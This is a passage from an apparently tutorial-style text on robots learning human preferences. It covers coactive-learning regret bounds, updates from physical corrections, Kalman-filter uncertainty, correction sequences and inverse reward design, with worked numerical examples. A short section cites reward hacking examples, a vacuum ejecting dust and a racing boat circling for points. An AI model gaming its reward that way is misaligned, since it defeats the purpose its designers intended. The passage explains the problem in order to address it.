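REG_T = (1/T) Σ [R*(ξ*_t) − R*(ξ_t)]

The guarantee depends on how much her feedback improves the plan. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback strictly α-informative if it always recovers at least a fraction α of the reward the robot was missing. (This α describes the person. The perceptron's step size is fixed at 1.) In the first round above, she gained 0.2 out of a possible 0.4, and in the other two rounds she returned her best path, so her feedback is strictly ½-informative. To allow for worse feedback, they add a slack term δ_t:

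R*(ξ̄_t) − R*(ξ_t) ≥ α[R*(ξ*_t) − R*(ξ_t)] − δ_t

Suppose her reward is θ*·Φ and no feature vector is longer than B. Then

REG_T ≤ 2B‖θ*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ δ_t

The proof compares how fast the weights grow with how fast her improvements add up. Write Δ_t for the feature difference in round t. Expanding the square,

‖θ̂_{t+1}‖² = ‖θ̂_t‖² + 2θ̂_t·Δ_t + ‖Δ_t‖²

The middle term cannot be positive, because the robot proposed the path with the highest score under θ̂_t. The last term is at most 4B². So after T rounds, ‖θ̂_{T+1}‖ is at most 2B√T.

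The final weights are also the sum of all the feature differences, so θ*·θ̂_{T+1} = Σ θ*·Δ_t, which is the total reward gained through her improvements. In the example, the three gains of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1.2, which matches the dot product of the true and final weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total gain is at most ‖θ*‖ × 2B√T. By the definition of informative feedback, it is at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Rearranging and dividing by αT gives the bound.

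The algorithm doesn't need to know α. To bound expected regret, the inequality only needs to hold on average over her choices. But the bound can be very loose. In the three rounds above, average regret is 0.47 and the bound is 10.4. The bound would fall below 0.6, the worst regret in the table, only after about 900 rounds of such feedback.

Shivaswamy and Joachims show that no coactive algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Their proof gives every round its own feature, so nothing learned in one round helps in another. An algorithm can learn faster when the number of features, d, is fixed. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) multiplies the perceptron's running sum of feature differences by a matrix that shrinks directions in which past differences were large. If the person always returns her best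 option, total regret grows only in proportion to d log T. Sakaue also assumes a linear utility.

### What the slack absorbs

The proof uses linearity when it equates θ*·Δ_t with the reward she gained. Suppose instead that her reward is R*(ξ) = θ*·Φ(ξ) + r(ξ), where r is the part that no feature measures. If her feedback is strictly α-informative by her true reward, the same proof works with

δ_t = r(ξ̄_t) − r(ξ_t)

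So the slack is the part of each improvement that the robot doesn't measure. (The 2015 paper allows negative slack, so a round in which r gets worse can offset another.) If she rarely corrects anything the robot doesn't measure, the average slack goes to zero and so does the bound on regret. If the average slack stays at some positive value, the bound never falls below that value divided by α. Once that quotient exceeds the largest regret possible on the task, the bound guarantees nothing. A person who makes small improvements has a small α, so this happens at a lower average slack.

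The robot from the three rounds can illustrate the floor. It now proposes the low path, but suppose this path tips the cup, which lowers her reward by 1. Her true rewards are −2.2 for the high path, −2.0 for the middle and −2.8 for the low, so she returns the middle path. The weights move from (−0.2, −0.5) to (−0.4, −0.3), and the robot proposes the high path. She returns the middle path again, which moves the weights back to (−0.2, −0.5), and the robot proposes the low path again.

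This cycle never ends. The middle path's features lie halfway between those of the other two, so no weights can rank it above both. Her regret alternates between 0.8 and 0.2, and the slack alternates between 1 and 0, so both average 0.5. Since she always returns her best path, α is 1, and the average regret equals the floor. In the earlier examples, a Bayesian robot became confident of a wrong answer, whereas this one keeps switching between the other two paths. Anyone who reads the log can see that she makes the same correction every time, but the perceptron doesn't use that pattern.

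Sakaue measures regret by comparing only the linear utilities of the robot's choice and the person's actual choice. By that measure, the middle path is 0.2 worse than the low one and 0.2 better than the high one, so the cycling robot averages zero regret even though it spills her coffee every other time.

Shivaswamy and Joachims ran the perceptron on a Yahoo collection of search results that people had rated for relevance. When they generated feedback from the best linear fit to the ratings, regret approached zero. When they used the ratings themselves, which no linear model fits perfectly, regret levelled off above zero. They measured regret against the linear fit in both cases, so these values exclude anything in the ratings that the fit misses.

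They also checked whether people's behaviour yields improvements. Sixteen students each answered ten questions using Google, and the researchers rebuilt each ranking by moving the clicked results to the top. According to independent assessors' judgements, the new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The feedback remained accurate for students who were shown the results in reverse order without being told. However, in *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation*, Raman, Joachims and colleagues (2013) found that coactive algorithms can become unstable when feedback is noisy and biased, and proposed perturbing what the system presents.

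### Improving a robot's trajectories

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, used the perceptron to teach two robots with seven-jointed arms. Users first watched the robot's planned trajectory in a simulator and could then improve it in one of three ways:

- **Re-ranking:** the user looked through the robot's ranked list and clicked on the first trajectory better than the one at the top.
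- **Moving the arm:** on the Baxter robot, the user held the wrist, which made the arm effectively weightless, and moved a badly placed waypoint.
- **Moving a marker:** the PR2 robot has no such mode, so the user dragged the waypoint on a screen.

The tests covered 35 household tasks on the PR2 and 16 grocery checkout tasks on Baxter, including pouring water, carrying eggs and moving a knife near a person. The designers supplied many features. Some labelled objects as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic, so the robot could learn, for example, to keep water away from laptops. Another 75 described the trajectory, including how far the object tilted. The paper's regret proof assumes that the user's scoring function is linear in these features.

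Jain and colleagues compared the perceptron with a planner that only avoided collisions, a planner with hand-coded preferences, and an online version of maximum margin planning that treated every improvement as an optimal demonstration. An expert had rated 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5. The table gives the rating of each method's top choice as a fraction of the best available rating, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback with no earlier training.

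| Method | Grocery checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance only | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hand-coded preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Online maximum margin planning | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Preference Perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Maximum margin planning did badly because it was trained to score each improvement above all other trajectories, including later and better improvements, so its training examples contradicted one another. It came fairly close to the perceptron on household tasks that mainly concerned the object in the robot's hand (0.83 against 0.93), but not on those with a person nearby (0.36 against 0.78). The comparison shows that treating an improvement as an optimum hurts performance, but it does not show how the methods would compare on real demonstrations. The perceptron's remaining shortfall comes from early mistakes and any preferences that the features could not express.

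The researchers also trained a ranking method on the expert's ratings. At first it outperformed the perceptron on new tasks, but the perceptron overtook it after about five rounds of feedback.

In a user study, five people trained Baxter and two trained the PR2 on ten tasks each until they were satisfied. On average, they re-ranked three times and corrected waypoints twice per task, and training Baxter took 5.5 minutes. They corrected more waypoints on harder tasks, where a precise change mattered. The Baxter users gave their own results average ratings between 3.0 and 4.4 out of 5, and two of the five rated trajectories taught by others above their own.

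## Pushes on a robot arm: learning from physical corrections

Most robots treat a push on a moving arm as a disturbance. The usual method, impedance control, makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. The arm yields when a person pushes it and returns to the path when she lets go. If the path carries her coffee too high above the table, she has to hold the arm down for the whole trip.

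In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) argued that such pushes are usually intentional and so carry information about what the person wants. Their robot revises its weights while the person is still pushing and changes the rest of the same trip, whereas the coactive robots described above improved only on their next attempt. Losey and colleagues later gave a fuller account, with simulations and a second user study. Both papers start from a general decision problem and reach the feature-difference update through a series of approximations, each of which discards part of that problem.

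### A decision problem with a hidden objective

Let x be the state of the arm (its joint positions and velocities), u_r the torques that the robot applies and u_h the torques that result from her push. The reward at each moment is

r = θ·φ − λ‖u_h‖²

where φ holds the feature values at that moment, which add up to Φ over a trajectory. The second term penalises her effort, since the robot should do the task properly without her help.

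Only the person knows θ. This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden and the agent has to infer it from observations. Here θ is the hidden part and her pushes are the observations. The robot interprets them with a Boltzmann model in which β = 1:

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ))

As in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, Q assumes optimal behaviour from the next step on, so in this model she pushes as if the robot would understand her completely by then.

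Solving the POMDP would give the best possible response to a push, but nobody can solve it in time. For an arm with seven joints and three features, the state has 17 dimensions. Losey and colleagues note that recent solvers could not find an exact solution within a second even for a toy problem with four dimensions.

The first approximation replaces the POMDP with a QMDP, which assumes that the robot will learn θ at the next time step. The problem then splits into estimating θ from her pushes and acting well on the current estimate. Under this assumption, the robot has no reason to explore. If it is unsure whether she minds height, it won't raise the cup a little to see whether she objects, because it expects to know the answer at the next step anyway. It also never plans around her future pushes, which is intentional because the robot shouldn't rely on her to move the arm.

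The robot then keeps a MAP estimate θ̂ instead of a probability for every θ, so it no longer tracks its uncertainty about θ. It also plans a single trajectory ξ_r, which maximizes θ̂·Φ(ξ), instead of computing the best action in every state, and follows that trajectory under impedance control.

After each update, the robot replans the whole trajectory from the start of the task. Replanning from the arm's current position would save time, but the new plan would pass through wherever the person had pushed the arm, so she would feel no resistance and couldn't tell what the robot was going to do next.

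### From a push to a trajectory

Computing Q for every candidate θ is also too slow, so the robot converts her push into a whole trajectory ξ_h that she might have intended. It uses a deformation rule from earlier work by Losey and O'Malley:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

U_h contains her push at the current time and zeros at all other times, μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path, and the matrix A links each waypoint to its neighbours.

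Suppose the planned path is a straight line 0.2 above the table, with fixed ends and three evenly spaced waypoints between them. A common choice of A penalises changes in velocity along the deformation:

| | Waypoint 1 | Waypoint 2 | Waypoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waypoint 1** | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Waypoint 2** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Waypoint 3** | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The middle column of A⁻¹ is (0.5, 1, 0.5). If she pushes down at the middle waypoint, and μ times her push is −0.1, the three waypoints drop by 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05. Their total height falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If the ends are 1.0 apart, the path lengthens from 1.00 to 1.02. The feature difference is therefore 0.02 for length and −0.2 for height.

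Part of this evidence comes from the designer's choice of A. If A were the identity matrix, only the middle waypoint would move, the total height would fall by 0.1, and the same push would count half as much. Bajcsy and colleagues used a matrix based on acceleration, and Losey and colleagues used one based on velocity. The rule also produces the same ξ_h from the same push whether the person wants the cup low all the way or only wants it to pass under a lamp.

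### From a trajectory to new weights

The robot now needs the probability of ξ_h under each θ. Losey and colleagues assume that she favours trajectories with a high reward but wants to stay close to the robot's plan, since moving the arm takes effort:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) / ∫ exp(θ·Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖²) dξ

The integral covers every trajectory she could have intended. Laplace's method approximates an integral of this kind by replacing the exponent with its second-order Taylor expansion around one point, which turns it into a Gaussian integral with a known value. Expanding around ξ_r and keeping only the value of the exponent there gives exp(θ·Φ(ξ_r)) for the denominator, so

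P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp(θ·[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The prior is a Gaussian centred on the robot's initial weights θ̂_0, with variance α in every direction. If her pushes are independent of one another given θ, their log-probabilities add up, and the MAP estimate is the θ that maximises

θ·Σ[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − ‖θ − θ̂_0‖² / (2α)

where the sum runs over all pushes so far. The effort terms have dropped out because they don't contain θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

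θ̂ = θ̂_0 + α Σ[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

Each new push adds one term to the sum, so the robot can update its last estimate without storing the earlier pushes:

θ̂′ = θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

This is the feature-difference update. Suppose the robot in the example starts with weights of −1 on length and 0 on height. With α = 1, the push changes them to −0.98 and −0.2, so the robot prefers a lower path for the rest of the trip.

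### What the missing normaliser would have done

The exact gradient of the log-likelihood for one push has the maximum-entropy form, Φ(ξ_h) − E_θ[Φ], where the average is over all the trajectories the person might have intended. The update replaces this average with the features of the robot's own plan. Unlike the average, these features don't change with θ, so the approximate log-likelihood is linear in θ and has no maximum, and only the prior keeps the estimate finite.

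Laplace's method is most accurate around the peak of the exponent. The robot's plan is the peak for its current weights, but to learn, the robot has to compare those weights with others for which the plan is not the peak. The derivation also drops two factors from the full Gaussian integral. One lowers the probability of weights under which the person should have pushed much further than she did, and the other accounts for the curvature of the reward.

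A simplified case has an exact solution. Suppose only θ, the weight on height, is unknown, the robot's estimate starts at zero, and changing the total height by δ takes her 5δ² of effort. Her pushes follow a Gaussian with mean θ/10, so a weight of −2 best explains a push of −0.2. The robot makes the same trip several times without replanning, she makes the same push each time, and α is 1.

| Number of pushes | Estimate, exact normaliser | Estimate, approximate normaliser | Standard deviation, exact | Standard deviation, approximate |
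|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.18 | −0.2 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 10 | −1.0 | −2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 100 | −1.8 | −20 | 0.30 | 1 |

After one push, the exact and approximate estimates are almost the same. After a hundred, the exact estimate is approaching −2, while the approximate one has reached −20. The approximate posterior also never narrows, because adding a linear term to the logarithm of a Gaussian shifts its mean without changing its variance. The variance stays at α, which is both the prior variance and the step size.

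In practice, the robot replans after every push, and the person stops pushing once the cup is low enough. Her stopping limits the weights, which the likelihood alone would not do. This works if changing the measured features can fix what bothers her. If it can't, she keeps pushing and the weights keep changing, as in the cycle between the high and low paths in the coactive example.

### The same arithmetic as the perceptron

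The update would be the Preference Perceptron if ξ_h were the robot's plan with one waypoint corrected, and online maximum margin planning without the loss if ξ_h were a new demonstration. The perceptron's regret bound does not automatically apply, because in coactive learning the person provides the improved trajectory herself. Here the software constructs ξ_h from a force, and she never sees or approves it. The bound's proof also requires the robot's plan to be optimal under its current weights, but a trajectory optimiser for a real arm may find only a local optimum.

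### Does learning from pushes help?

Losey and colleagues first measured how much their approximations hurt performance in a simulation simple enough for the QMDP to be solved. A point robot carried a cup across a plane, and the simulated person wanted it closer to the table. The weight on height was either 0 or 1, and the QMDP robot started with a probability of 0.1 on the correct value, 1. When the person's pushes followed the Boltzmann model, normalised regret was 0.55 for the QMDP and 0.62 for the online update. When she instead guided the robot back to her preferred path whenever it strayed too far, the QMDP again did somewhat better, because it needed a correction at one fewer time step. In both cases the difference was small compared with the difference between either method and impedance control.

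The comparison does not measure how much the QMDP approximation hurts performance, since both robots use it. It also has only one unknown weight, with two possible values, so the errors that arise when one push changes several features cannot occur.

In another simulation, the person wanted the robot to keep a cup of coffee away from her laptop. One robot adopted the deformed trajectory ξ_h as its new plan and learned nothing about her reward. Each of seven pushes bent its path a little further. The learning robot replanned the whole path after each update and avoided the laptop on its own after four pushes. A learned reward also applies in places where she hasn't pushed the robot, so a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will stay close to the next one.

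The first user study used a JACO2 arm with seven joints. Ten people with technical backgrounds but no experience with this robot corrected it in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it lower and keeping it away from a laptop. Each participant tried every task twice with a learning robot and twice with one that used only impedance control. The researchers chose the objective and showed participants the robot's initial path and the desired one.

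Participants used significantly less force and spent significantly less time pushing with the learning robot than with impedance control, and the robot's path was closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for impedance control, and its collaboration at 4.8, against 1.8. They did not find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly.

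Each task had only two features, path length and the feature that needed correcting, and one weight to learn. The hypothesis space therefore contained the right answer, and the robot couldn't attribute a push to the wrong task feature. The study is good evidence that, under those conditions, learning from a push works better than ignoring it.

### Learning about one feature at a time

With more features, the feature-difference update also learns from accidental changes, such as the turn of the wrist when the person pulls the cup down. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and the person has to push again to undo it. They call the ordinary update all-at-once learning.

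Their alternative assumes that she means to change a single feature with each push, though it may be a different one each time. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), announced the paper that introduced this idea, whose abstract gives the motive: real users don't provide optimal corrections. If she wanted to change only the weight on feature i, a perfect push would move the features in the direction

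J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_r) / ∂θ̂_i

which is how the features of the robot's best path change when that weight changes. The robot models her actual feature difference ΔΦ as likely to point along J_i or directly against it:

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i·ΔΦ|)

It then chooses the feature i that makes ΔΦ most probable. Computing J_i in real time is too hard because it requires the derivative of an optimal trajectory. The method therefore assumes that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature, which reduces the rule to finding the feature that changed most and updating only its weight.

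The simplification ignores links between features. A lower path is often longer, so a perfect correction for height should change length too. The result also depends on the units of the features, which are scaled to have the same sensitivity.

Suppose a person wants only to lower the cup, and her push lowers it by 0.4 and tilts it by 0.2, in scaled units. All-at-once learning changes the weights on both height and tilt, while one-at-a-time learning changes only the weight on height, as she intended. But if her grip slips and the push lowers the cup by 0.2 and tilts it by 0.3, one-at-a-time learning changes only the weight on tilt, which she didn't mean to correct, and not the weight on height.

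Losey and colleagues compared the two rules in simulation with three features: path length, height above the table and distance from the person. The simulated person wanted the cup lower and had no preference about its distance from her. When she corrected the robot perfectly, both rules performed the same. The researchers then added random noise to her pushes, with a bias that pulled the cup towards her body. Over 100 simulations, she corrected the all-at-once robot in an average of 5.24 time steps and the one-at-a-time robot in 3.56. She spent much of the extra time undoing a preference about distance that she had taught the robot early in the task.

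They then ran a user study with twelve people, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds. The robot measured path length, height above the table and the tilt of the cup. In one task only its weight on height was wrong, and in the other its weights on height and tilt were wrong. Every participant did both tasks with both rules. The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using and how the rule worked, but not how to teach the robot.

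| Measure | Height weight wrong | Height and tilt weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Tilt of the final learned path | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Height of the final learned path | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
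| Time and force spent pushing | No significant effect | No significant effect |

One-at-a-time learning protected the weight on tilt when it was already correct, but the robot then learned height less well. Pushes like the one with the slipping grip would produce this pattern, though the study did not isolate the cause. Losey and colleagues suggest that the restriction becomes more useful as the teaching becomes more complex, but a comparison of two tasks is weak evidence for a trend.

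The saving in effort seen in simulation also did not occur with people, who pushed for about as long and as hard with either rule. The learning rule had no significant overall effect on the regret of the paths the robot executed. However, people rated the one-at-a-time robot as better at learning what they intended and less likely to need a correction undone.

Updating only one feature's weight can't help when the person cares about something the robot doesn't measure. Suppose the robot in the coffee cup example has weights of −2 on length and −1 on height, so it plans the high path, and she pushes the arm onto the detour that keeps the cup level. The feature difference is 1.0 for length and 0.1 for height. With α = 1, both rules raise the weight on length from −2 to −1, and all-at-once learning also raises the weight on height to −0.9. Either way, the robot concludes that she minds long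 paths less than it thought. The one-at-a-time rule always attributes the push to one of the robot's own features. Bobu and colleagues ask instead whether those features can explain the push at all.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

The feature-difference update gives the robot an estimate but no useful measure of its uncertainty. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, illustrate the problem with a robot that carries coffee past a laptop with a table nearby. The person pushes the robot away from the laptop, which also happens to move it away from the table. The robot learns to avoid both, when it should be confident about the laptop and unsure about the table.

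Their solution is a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from a series of noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is θ, which may drift a little between corrections, and the measurements are the features of her corrected trajectories. The update becomes

θ̂′ = θ̂ + K(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

with a gain matrix K where the step size α used to be. If P is the covariance of the estimate, M that of the drift in her preferences and N that of the noise in her corrections, then

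K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

P′ = (I − KH)(P + M)

H is the derivative of the best path's features with respect to the weights, so it measures how much her behavior should change when her preferences change. For a single weight that starts at P = 1, with H = 0.5, N = 0.25 and no drift, the gain is 1 for the first correction, 0.67 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The variance falls from 1 to 0.5, then 0.33, then 0.25. The robot therefore takes smaller steps as it becomes more certain, which it could not do with the fixed α.

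To get this form, Losey and O'Malley assume that she intends the best trajectory under her true weights and misses it by Gaussian noise. This assumption is stronger than the one in coactive learning, which only requires her correction to improve the trajectory. They tested the filter on simulated people who break the stronger assumption by moving only the waypoint furthest from its intended position towards that position. The robot had to learn weights for a laptop and a table in 48 possible environments. The filter had lower error and regret than the perceptron, whose step size they had matched to the filter's average gain.

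A robot that tracks its uncertainty can also choose which environment to learn in. In the same simulations, a robot that picked the environment expected to shrink P the most learned quickly, especially when only one of the two weights was still uncertain. Once the corrections stop, the robot can plan cautiously by using the least favourable of several plausible sets of weights.

The filter can predict how much a correction will shrink P before the person gives it, because the formula for P′ does not use that correction. Her past corrections affect P′ only through the estimate at which the robot evaluates H. So P shrinks in much the same way whether her corrections fit the model perfectly or no weights can explain them. P is a useful measure of uncertainty in the laptop example, where the model includes both features, but a robot that cannot measure tilt will become just as confident in the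 wrong weights.

Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, updated the robot's trajectory directly from a person's pushes. This method doesn't need reward features that explain each push, but it also doesn't learn a reward that the robot could apply elsewhere.

### Pushes that belong together

The derivation added up the log-probabilities of separate pushes, which is valid only if the pushes are independent given θ. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this assumption fails badly. Two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, so to move the bag to the other side she must briefly squeeze or stretch it, then move the second arm to restore its shape. Her first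 push, taken alone, suggests that she doesn't care about the bag's shape.

Li and colleagues score the whole sequence instead. If ξ_1, …, ξ_K are the trajectories after each of her K corrections and a_1, …, a_K are the corrections themselves, the score is

D(θ) = Σ α^(K−t) θ·Φ(ξ_t) − γ Σ ‖a_t‖²

Here α discounts earlier trajectories and γ sets the penalty on effort. The score includes the intermediate trajectories as well as the final one, because a person usually won't accept a crushed bag now to get a better path later.

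Li and colleagues also use Laplace's method for the normaliser, but they keep its dependence on θ. The log-likelihood is D(θ) minus the highest score that any sequence of K corrections could have achieved under θ, much like the score in Ng and Russell's algorithm. Weights therefore lose probability if different pushes would have scored much higher under them, a check that the linear approximation dropped. Finding the best sequence is slow because the robot has to search over both the timing and the content of the corrections, so they compute it in advance for a limited set of candidate weights.

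Nine people took part in the grocery bag study, with five attempts each. The robots had to identify the right reward among three candidates. Scoring the whole sequence identified it 82% of the time, compared with 53% for comparing only the final trajectory with the initial one. Treating the pushes as independent was right 31% of the time, about chance, and when the right reward led early, that lead tended to disappear as more pushes arrived. In an online study with fifteen people, the final trajectory was nearly as informative as the sequence when there was only one robot to correct, but much less informative when there were two. The true reward was always among the candidates, so the reward model had no error to overcome, and the gains come from a better model of how people correct robots.

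### Timing, scenes and exploration

The feature-difference update does not change the robot's reward estimate while the person leaves the arm alone, because the feature difference is then zero. But her choice of when to step in is also evidence of what she wants. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used both the corrected paths and the timing of the interventions in 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a seven-jointed arm. They assumed that a person prefers her corrected path to the rest of the robot's plan, and that she judges the robot's behaviour to be getting steadily worse until she intervenes. They then trained functions to score the robot's states in agreement with these preferences.

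The corrected paths were especially good for inferring the intended goal, but the period before the intervention was better for predicting when the person would intervene. A model trained on that period mispredicted the time of intervention by about 0.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for models trained on the corrected paths. A combined model did well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections it had not seen in training.

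The type of function mattered even more. With comparisons between whole trajectories, the setting closest to the feature-difference update, a weighted sum of features gave a divergence of 1.70 from the target distribution over goals, and a small neural network gave 0.70. With moment-by-moment comparisons of the two paths, the weighted sum gave 1.57 and the network gave 0.07. Wang and Fitzgerald used features such as progress and the legibility of the motion, so the size of the gap may differ for height and tilt, but the results are a reason for caution about assuming that reward is linear. They have not yet used the learned functions to control a robot.

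People's corrections may also depend on the robot itself. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) studies two such factors, how capable the robot is and how easily people can read its movements. The feature-difference update has no term for either factor.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, take a different approach to unintended learning. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. So they keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move the laptop instead, which leaves the moved object as the only explanation for her correction. In a test with a harmless cup beside the laptop, none of their models could identify the laptop as the problem from corrections to the robot's path, but one could from edits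 to the scene. The researchers generated all the corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study, so it is unclear whether people would find this way of correcting a robot natural.

Corrections can also guide a robot without serving as evidence about reward. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), human corrections determine when a robot should depart from its existing behaviour and which directions it should explore, while a separate task reward determines what it finally learns. An awkward push can send the exploration in an unhelpful direction, but it can't change the task reward, which someone has to supply first, usually by writing it down.

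## A written reward function as evidence: inverse reward design

An engineer usually writes a reward function with a few situations in mind. When the robot encounters others she never considered, the same function may reward behavior she would hate. In inverse reward design, the robot treats her written reward, called the proxy, as evidence about what she wants, much as it would treat a demonstration or a corrective push.

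Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target over lawns and dirt paths. She trains a perception system to recognise each kind of ground, then writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. Once deployed, the robot comes to a patch of lava. The perception system was not trained on lava and classifies it more or less at random, so the reward for crossing it is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in.

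This failure is a negative side effect, or harm caused by a reward that leaves out something important. The method also addresses reward hacking, where an agent earns the written reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Examples include a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust to collect more and a boat in a racing game that circles to gather points and never finishes the race.

### Designing a reward

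Inverse reward design inverts a problem that comes from work on animal motivation. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the optimal reward function as the one that leads an agent learning from it to the highest average fitness across a range of environments, where a fitness function scores the agent's whole life.

The optimal reward can differ from fitness. In one of their simulations, an agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every time step in which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst, and many of them produced fitter agents than any reward based on hunger alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. All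 the rewards that beat the hunger-only ones penalised thirst in this way, and the best penalty was small because an agent penalised too heavily for thirst neglected its food.

So a designer can have a good reason to write down something other than what she wants, if the agent is a limited learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider the opposite case, where the designer is the limited party and the proxy differs from her true reward because she makes mistakes. The two problems share most of their parts:

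| | Reward design problem | Inverse reward design problem |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, θ* | The designer knows it, at least implicitly | The robot infers it |
| Training environment, M̃ | Given | Given |
| Set of proxies she could write | Given | Given |
| Agent model, π | Given | Given |
| Proxy, θ̃ | The designer chooses it | Given |

The agent model π(ξ | θ̃, M̃) is the probability that a robot takes trajectory ξ in the training environment M̃ if its reward is θ̃. The designer wants a proxy that makes the robot's behaviour there earn a high true reward. To infer the true reward from the proxy, the robot also needs a prior over true rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on this work, points out that the set of possible true rewards can differ from the set of proxies.

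### The designer as an imperfect chooser

The central assumption is that a proxy is likely to the extent that it leads to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment. Two nested Boltzmann models express this assumption.

The inner model describes the robot. The designer expects it to follow the maximum-entropy distribution, with probabilities proportional to exp(θ̃·Φ(ξ)), so it is nearly optimal for whatever reward she writes. Its average feature totals under the proxy are

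Φ̃ = Σ π(ξ | θ̃, M̃) Φ(ξ)

The outer model describes the designer. Because the reward is linear, the average true reward that her proxy earns is θ*·Φ̃, and she picks a proxy with probability

P(θ̃ | θ*, M̃) ∝ exp(β θ*·Φ̃)

β sets how reliably the designer writes a proxy that works well in training. The numbers in a proxy affect the probability that she writes it only through the behaviour they produce in training, so any two proxies that produce the same behaviour there are equally likely.

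Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how people interpret language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Similarly, the robot interprets a reward by considering what other rewards the designer could have written and the environment she was writing for.

### The posterior and its normaliser

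Bayes' rule gives the posterior over the true reward:

P(θ | θ̃, M̃) ∝ P(θ) exp(β θ·Φ̃) / Z̃(θ)

The normaliser Z̃(θ) is the integral of exp(β θ·Φ̃′) over all the proxies θ̃′ the designer could have written, where Φ̃′ is the average behaviour that θ̃′ produces. It measures how well the available proxies could have served someone whose true reward is θ.

A small training map makes the calculation concrete. There are two routes to the target, one of 6 steps that crosses 4 cells of grass and one of 10 steps on dirt. Everyone agrees that a step costs 1. Alice may give grass a weight of −2, because she minds it, or 0, because she doesn't care, and the prior is one half on each. She writes a proxy that gives grass a weight of −2. (The weight on lava can wait, since the map has none.)

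With Alice's proxy, the grass route earns −14 and the dirt route −10, so the agent model takes the dirt route 98.2% of the time. If Alice minds grass, her average true reward is −10.07 with this proxy and would be −13.93 with the other. If she doesn't mind grass, the averages are −9.93 and −6.07 respectively. With β = 1, she therefore writes this proxy with probability 98% if she minds grass and 2% if she doesn't, and the posterior probability that she minds is 98%. With β = 0.1, that posterior is only 60%.

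Without the normaliser, the robot would compare exp(−10.07) with exp(−9.93) and conclude that she probably doesn't mind grass, with a posterior probability of 46% that she does. Someone who is indifferent to grass loses less on the grass route than someone who minds it, and no more on the dirt route, so any behaviour that sometimes crosses grass scores higher by the indifferent person's standards. The normaliser corrects for this by accounting for how much better she could have done.

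It also makes the result independent of each feature's zero point. If every trajectory's features shift by the same vector Φ_0, both exp(β θ·Φ̃) and Z̃(θ) gain a factor of exp(β θ·Φ_0), and the factors cancel.

On a realistic problem, Z̃(θ) is very hard to compute. Every Bayesian posterior has a normalizing constant, the sum over all hypotheses, but a sampler such as PolicyWalk uses only the ratio of two posterior values, where that constant cancels. Z̃(θ) changes with θ, so it stays in the ratio. Computing it for each θ requires integrating over proxies, and the robot must solve a planning problem for each proxy to find Φ̃′. Statisticians call a likelihood with this second constant doubly intractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations.

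### Sampling other proxies

The first approximation draws N proxies at random, plans with each in the training environment, and records the resulting feature totals Φ_i. The robot can reuse these totals for every candidate θ. It also plans with θ itself, which gives Φ_θ, and computes

Ẑ(θ) = exp(β θ·Φ_θ) + Σ exp(β θ·Φ_i)

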